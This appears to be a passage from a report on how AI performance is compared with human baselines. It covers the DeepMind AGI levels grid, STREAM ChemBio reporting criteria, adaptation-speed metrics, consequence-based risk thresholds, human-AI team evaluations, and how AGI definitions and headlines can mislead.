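| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
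| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | The chess program Stockfish |

A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals wrote short essays competently, but they were "Emerging" overall because they were still at the lowest level in mathematics and most other skills. The grid's main advantage is that it can record a large improvement in mathematics without implying the same improvement elsewhere.

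The grades are harder to apply than they look. Under the grid's rule, a system rated "Expert" at drawing should be better than 90% of people who can draw. Morris and colleagues gave DALL-E 2 that rating because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but "most people" could mean little more than half, and it includes many who can't draw at all.

An ordinary sample of people can't establish level 5 either. If an AI beats all 100 people in a random sample, up to about 3% of the population could still be better. Chess programs qualify for level 5 because they have beaten the champions.

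The biggest gap is in the choice of tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a general system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high. If the rule were 90%, a system that reached the level of the median skilled adult on 85 of 100 tasks would fail. If the testers then added 60 programming tasks and the same system passed them all, it would have passed 145 of 160, or 91%, and would count as a "Competent AGI".

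According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for having only two columns, "narrow" and "general". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose grades of generality instead. Grades describe a partly general system better, but someone still has to decide what counts as one task.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, sets out ten mental faculties to test, but it also changes which people AI is compared with. They are now a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. If one such adult in 200 can translate Japanese, a system could beat 99% of the sample and still be worse than every translator. It would be near the top of the new scale for translation and below level 2 on the old one. The new sample makes sense for attention or memory, which everyone uses, but it would make AI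 look far too good at professional skills.

### Reporting the comparison properly

Suppose a company announces that its model performs "at expert level" on a biology test. To meet the minimum requirements of *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the company would have to say how many experts took the test, what qualifications they had, how long they were given and which tools they could use. For full credit, it would also have to explain how it recruited and motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question and how uncertain their scores are. It would also have to disclose any important difference between the human test and the AI test.

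The standard illustrates its requirements with examples about an invented model and 15 invented experts. Combined, the examples show how much the details can matter.

| Who took the test | Conditions | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with PhDs | Eight hours for the test, with internet access but no AI | 62% | 51.7–72.3% |
| Model | Standard conditions, average of several runs | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% |
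| Model with extra software and a larger computing limit | Best of five runs | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% |

A company could quote the second row to make its model seem safe, saying that it falls short of experts, or the third row to impress customers, saying that it matches them. A fair announcement would include both scores and the fact that the experts had only one attempt.

Real reports have left out much of this information. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, which they had helped to write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least the minimum information, but none of the three did so for the other seven.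 For example, none included a sample question or specified what results would have changed the company's conclusion about risk.

The Gemini report compared its model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether the improvement mattered. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the report's six tests. Gemini outscored the experts on three, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error.

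Their correction shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to select every correct statement, while Gemini only had to choose one answer. The format can also hide progress between models. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but o3 scored 44% on the harder one, compared with 35% for o1.

*STREAM* covers only the reporting, so a company could get full credit for accurately describing an unfair test, though readers could at least see that it was unfair. The three reports also came out before the standard, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

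### Measuring how fast a system adapts

Better reporting doesn't help if human ability is the wrong standard. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people are specialists, because evolution made them good at what they needed to survive. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is brilliant only compared with other people, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure how quickly a system learns important new tasks, including some that no person can do.

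Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk disagree that people are specialists. They say a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention. That reply is more relevant to measurement, because every test has limits too.

Measuring speed also requires a target. The chapter on time limits described an invented AI that improves quickly towards a score of 60 and an expert who improves slowly towards 100. If those curves described learning, the time needed to reach a score $s$ would be

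$$t = \tau \ln\frac{Q}{Q-s}$$

where $Q$ is the final score and $\tau$ is one hour for the AI and eight hours for the expert. The AI reaches 50 in 1.8 hours and the expert in 5.5, so the AI learns three times as fast. If the target is 70, the expert needs 9.6 hours and the AI never gets there.

A learner's prior knowledge also matters. A model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles will seem to learn the next one very quickly. This is partly why the games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. Even in these games, the number of moves an AI needs is hard to interpret without knowing how many a person needs.

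Goldfeder and colleagues leave it to others to decide which tasks are important, so their definition still doesn't settle who should choose the tasks. It also still needs a human baseline, because nobody can otherwise check whether a system can learn to "exceed humans at any task humans can do".

They also predict that specialised systems will beat general ones, such as an AI that folds both proteins and laundry. On language benchmarks, however, general-purpose models overtook the systems that researchers had trained for each test. Speed of learning is still worth measuring. An employer whose software and rules change every year needs to know how well an AI copes with the next change, and a score on last year's tasks can't show that.

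### Choosing a threshold by its consequences

People who want to predict AI's effects on the world may not need to know whether it matches humans. An AI can be well below human level at a skill and still have the effects they care about, because it can make up for that weakness with a different strength. Early champion chess computers probably evaluated positions less well than grandmasters did, but they won by searching far more moves. An AI with poor judgement about research ideas might likewise succeed by testing all of them.

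An AI that finds a serious software flaw in only one attempt in 50 would make a poor security expert, but 200 independent attempts would give it a 98% chance of finding at least one such flaw. Partial automation can also have large effects, as in the earlier example where AI research became up to ten times as fast.

The level that matters can also be higher than the human one. An AI that matches an average researcher in ability, speed and cost is equivalent to one more researcher. To transform a field, it would have to be better, faster or cheaper. Ability is also the wrong thing to measure for some questions, such as whether an AI deserves moral consideration. Most people think animals deserve it, although animals would fail nearly every test in this report, so a high score can't settle the question for an AI.

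AI companies already use thresholds of this kind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both regard an AI as high risk if it could automate a junior AI researcher's work or substantially help a novice develop biological or chemical weapons. The first threshold still refers to a human job, but the second concerns how much the AI would change a person's abilities.

Consequences are hard to test safely, so someone has to choose a score that predicts them. In one of the standard's invented examples, eight biosecurity experts agree that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be very concerning. Concern would start at 45%, below the 62% that the invented experts averaged in the earlier example. A different panel might choose different numbers, and a company might be tempted to raise them when its model gets close. For full credit, companies must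 therefore say whether they registered how they would interpret the results before testing began.

Human scores remain useful for choosing such a threshold. If only a few hundred specialists can do something dangerous, an AI that lets anyone do it is a much bigger change than one that does what every biology student can already do.

### Testing people and AI together

Most people use AI as a helper, which is a reason to test people and AI together. *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) calls such tests "centaur evaluations" and argues that they would encourage developers to build AI that helps people instead of replacing them. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case and adds that current tests rarely reward useful habits such as asking questions or admitting doubt.

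The most accurate AI doesn't always make the best partner. Suppose one AI is right 90% of the time, but its mistakes are so convincing that its user corrects only 10% of them. A second AI is right 85% of the time but says when it is unsure, so its user corrects 60% of its mistakes. If neither user changes a correct answer to a wrong one, the first pair is right 91% of the time and the second pair 94%. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and others in which making an AI more accurate could make the human-AI team less effective.

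How people use the AI also matters. In another cited study, non-experts who asked a language model for feedback on their own writing came closer to expert quality. When the model wrote the first draft, experts did worse because they stayed too close to it.

For a first test, Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving real software problems to people alone, AI alone, people who work with AI in real time, and people who hand work back and forth with it. Researchers would measure how many problems each group solved, how long it took and how often people were right to overrule the AI. They would also test how people perform without AI's help before and after the experiment, to see whether they had learned anything or lost skills.

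Trials in which people work with AI are slow and expensive, and the results depend on how good the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using cheap tests of AI on its own for early screening, simulated users during development, and trials with real people only for systems that are nearly ready for use. They acknowledge that simulated users probably show less tiredness and bias than real people do.

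A more basic objection is that a good team result doesn't show that the team needs the person. Novices who used AI on biology tests beat experts, but the AI alone often did better still. The Swedish mammography trial had no AI-only group, so it couldn't show whether the same was true there. The design by Kulveit and colleagues includes such a group, so it could show that the person makes the result worse. That finding would give an employer a reason to replace people, even if the test's designers hoped for a different result.

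### Who gains from the definition?

These proposals can produce different verdicts on the same system. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones examines the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim combines arguments from 2023 to 2025, and the evidence comes from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
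|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if one accepts the selection of tasks |
| Replacing workers | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Position on the DeepMind grid | No, only "Emerging" |
| The full range of a well-educated adult's abilities | No, mainly because of weak long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No, because the best contest entry solved only 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
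| Nothing, because intelligence depends on what people value | No yes-or-no answer |

The first and fourth rows can both use a well-educated adult as the standard. In the first, AI has to beat that adult on a selection of tasks, but in the fourth it has to match the adult in all ten domains of the AGI score. Someone can therefore make the claim sound demanding by mentioning the educated adult, then defend it with the easier test.

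One verdict is already out of date. Four contest teams scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, though with programs built for the puzzles, and general-purpose models have since done very well on ARC-AGI-3. The definition based on learning might now support the claim, but testing it against the definition based on the full range of abilities would require new tests of memory.

Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote each definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, who can appeal and who may change the rules. The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft shows why these questions matter. Public reports suggest that OpenAI could at first decide for itself whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any declaration and that Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights until OpenAI reached AGI. An early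 declaration would therefore have benefited OpenAI, whereas Microsoft would have gained from a delay. In April 2026, the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technical milestones.

Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a financial interest doesn't make a definition wrong. The audit's own weakness is that its author chose and scored all the definitions, and nobody else has repeated it yet. But readers can easily ask its questions of any announcement. A company that picks the tasks, the people and the pass mark for its own product should expect readers to want an outside check.

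### Rewriting a headline

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of general intelligence has no definite meaning unless it specifies the range of tasks, how often each occurs, how performance is measured and what resources are allowed. For example, suppose a system gets full marks on 90% of tasks and zero on the rest. Its average score is 90%, but if performance is measured by the highest score it reaches on at least 95% of tasks, its result is zero.

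Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can change the verdict from yes to no. That is a good reason to publish scores along with verdicts. If each task is scored from 0 to 100, replacing 1% of the mix changes the average by at most one point, even when that change puts the system below the pass mark.

Anyone comparing AI with people also has to specify which people. The headline "AI is now better than doctors" leaves out details, such as which doctors, that Microsoft's 2025 study of diagnosis provides for the cheaper version of its AI system.

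| Choice | What the study compared |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Diagnosing simulated patients based on difficult published cases |
| People | 21 generalists, mostly in primary care, who worked alone and without reference sources |
| Time | An average of 11.8 minutes a case for the doctors |
| Cost | An estimated $2,396 a case for the AI's visits and tests, compared with $2,963 for the doctors' |
| Combining rule | The share of cases with a correct diagnosis |

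A more accurate version would read, "AI correctly diagnosed 80% of difficult simulated cases, compared with 20% for generalists who worked alone for about 12 minutes a case without references, and its visits and tests cost about a fifth less." An editor limited to a dozen words could print "AI beats unaided general doctors on hard simulated cases, at lower cost" and put the scores and the time in the article's first sentence.
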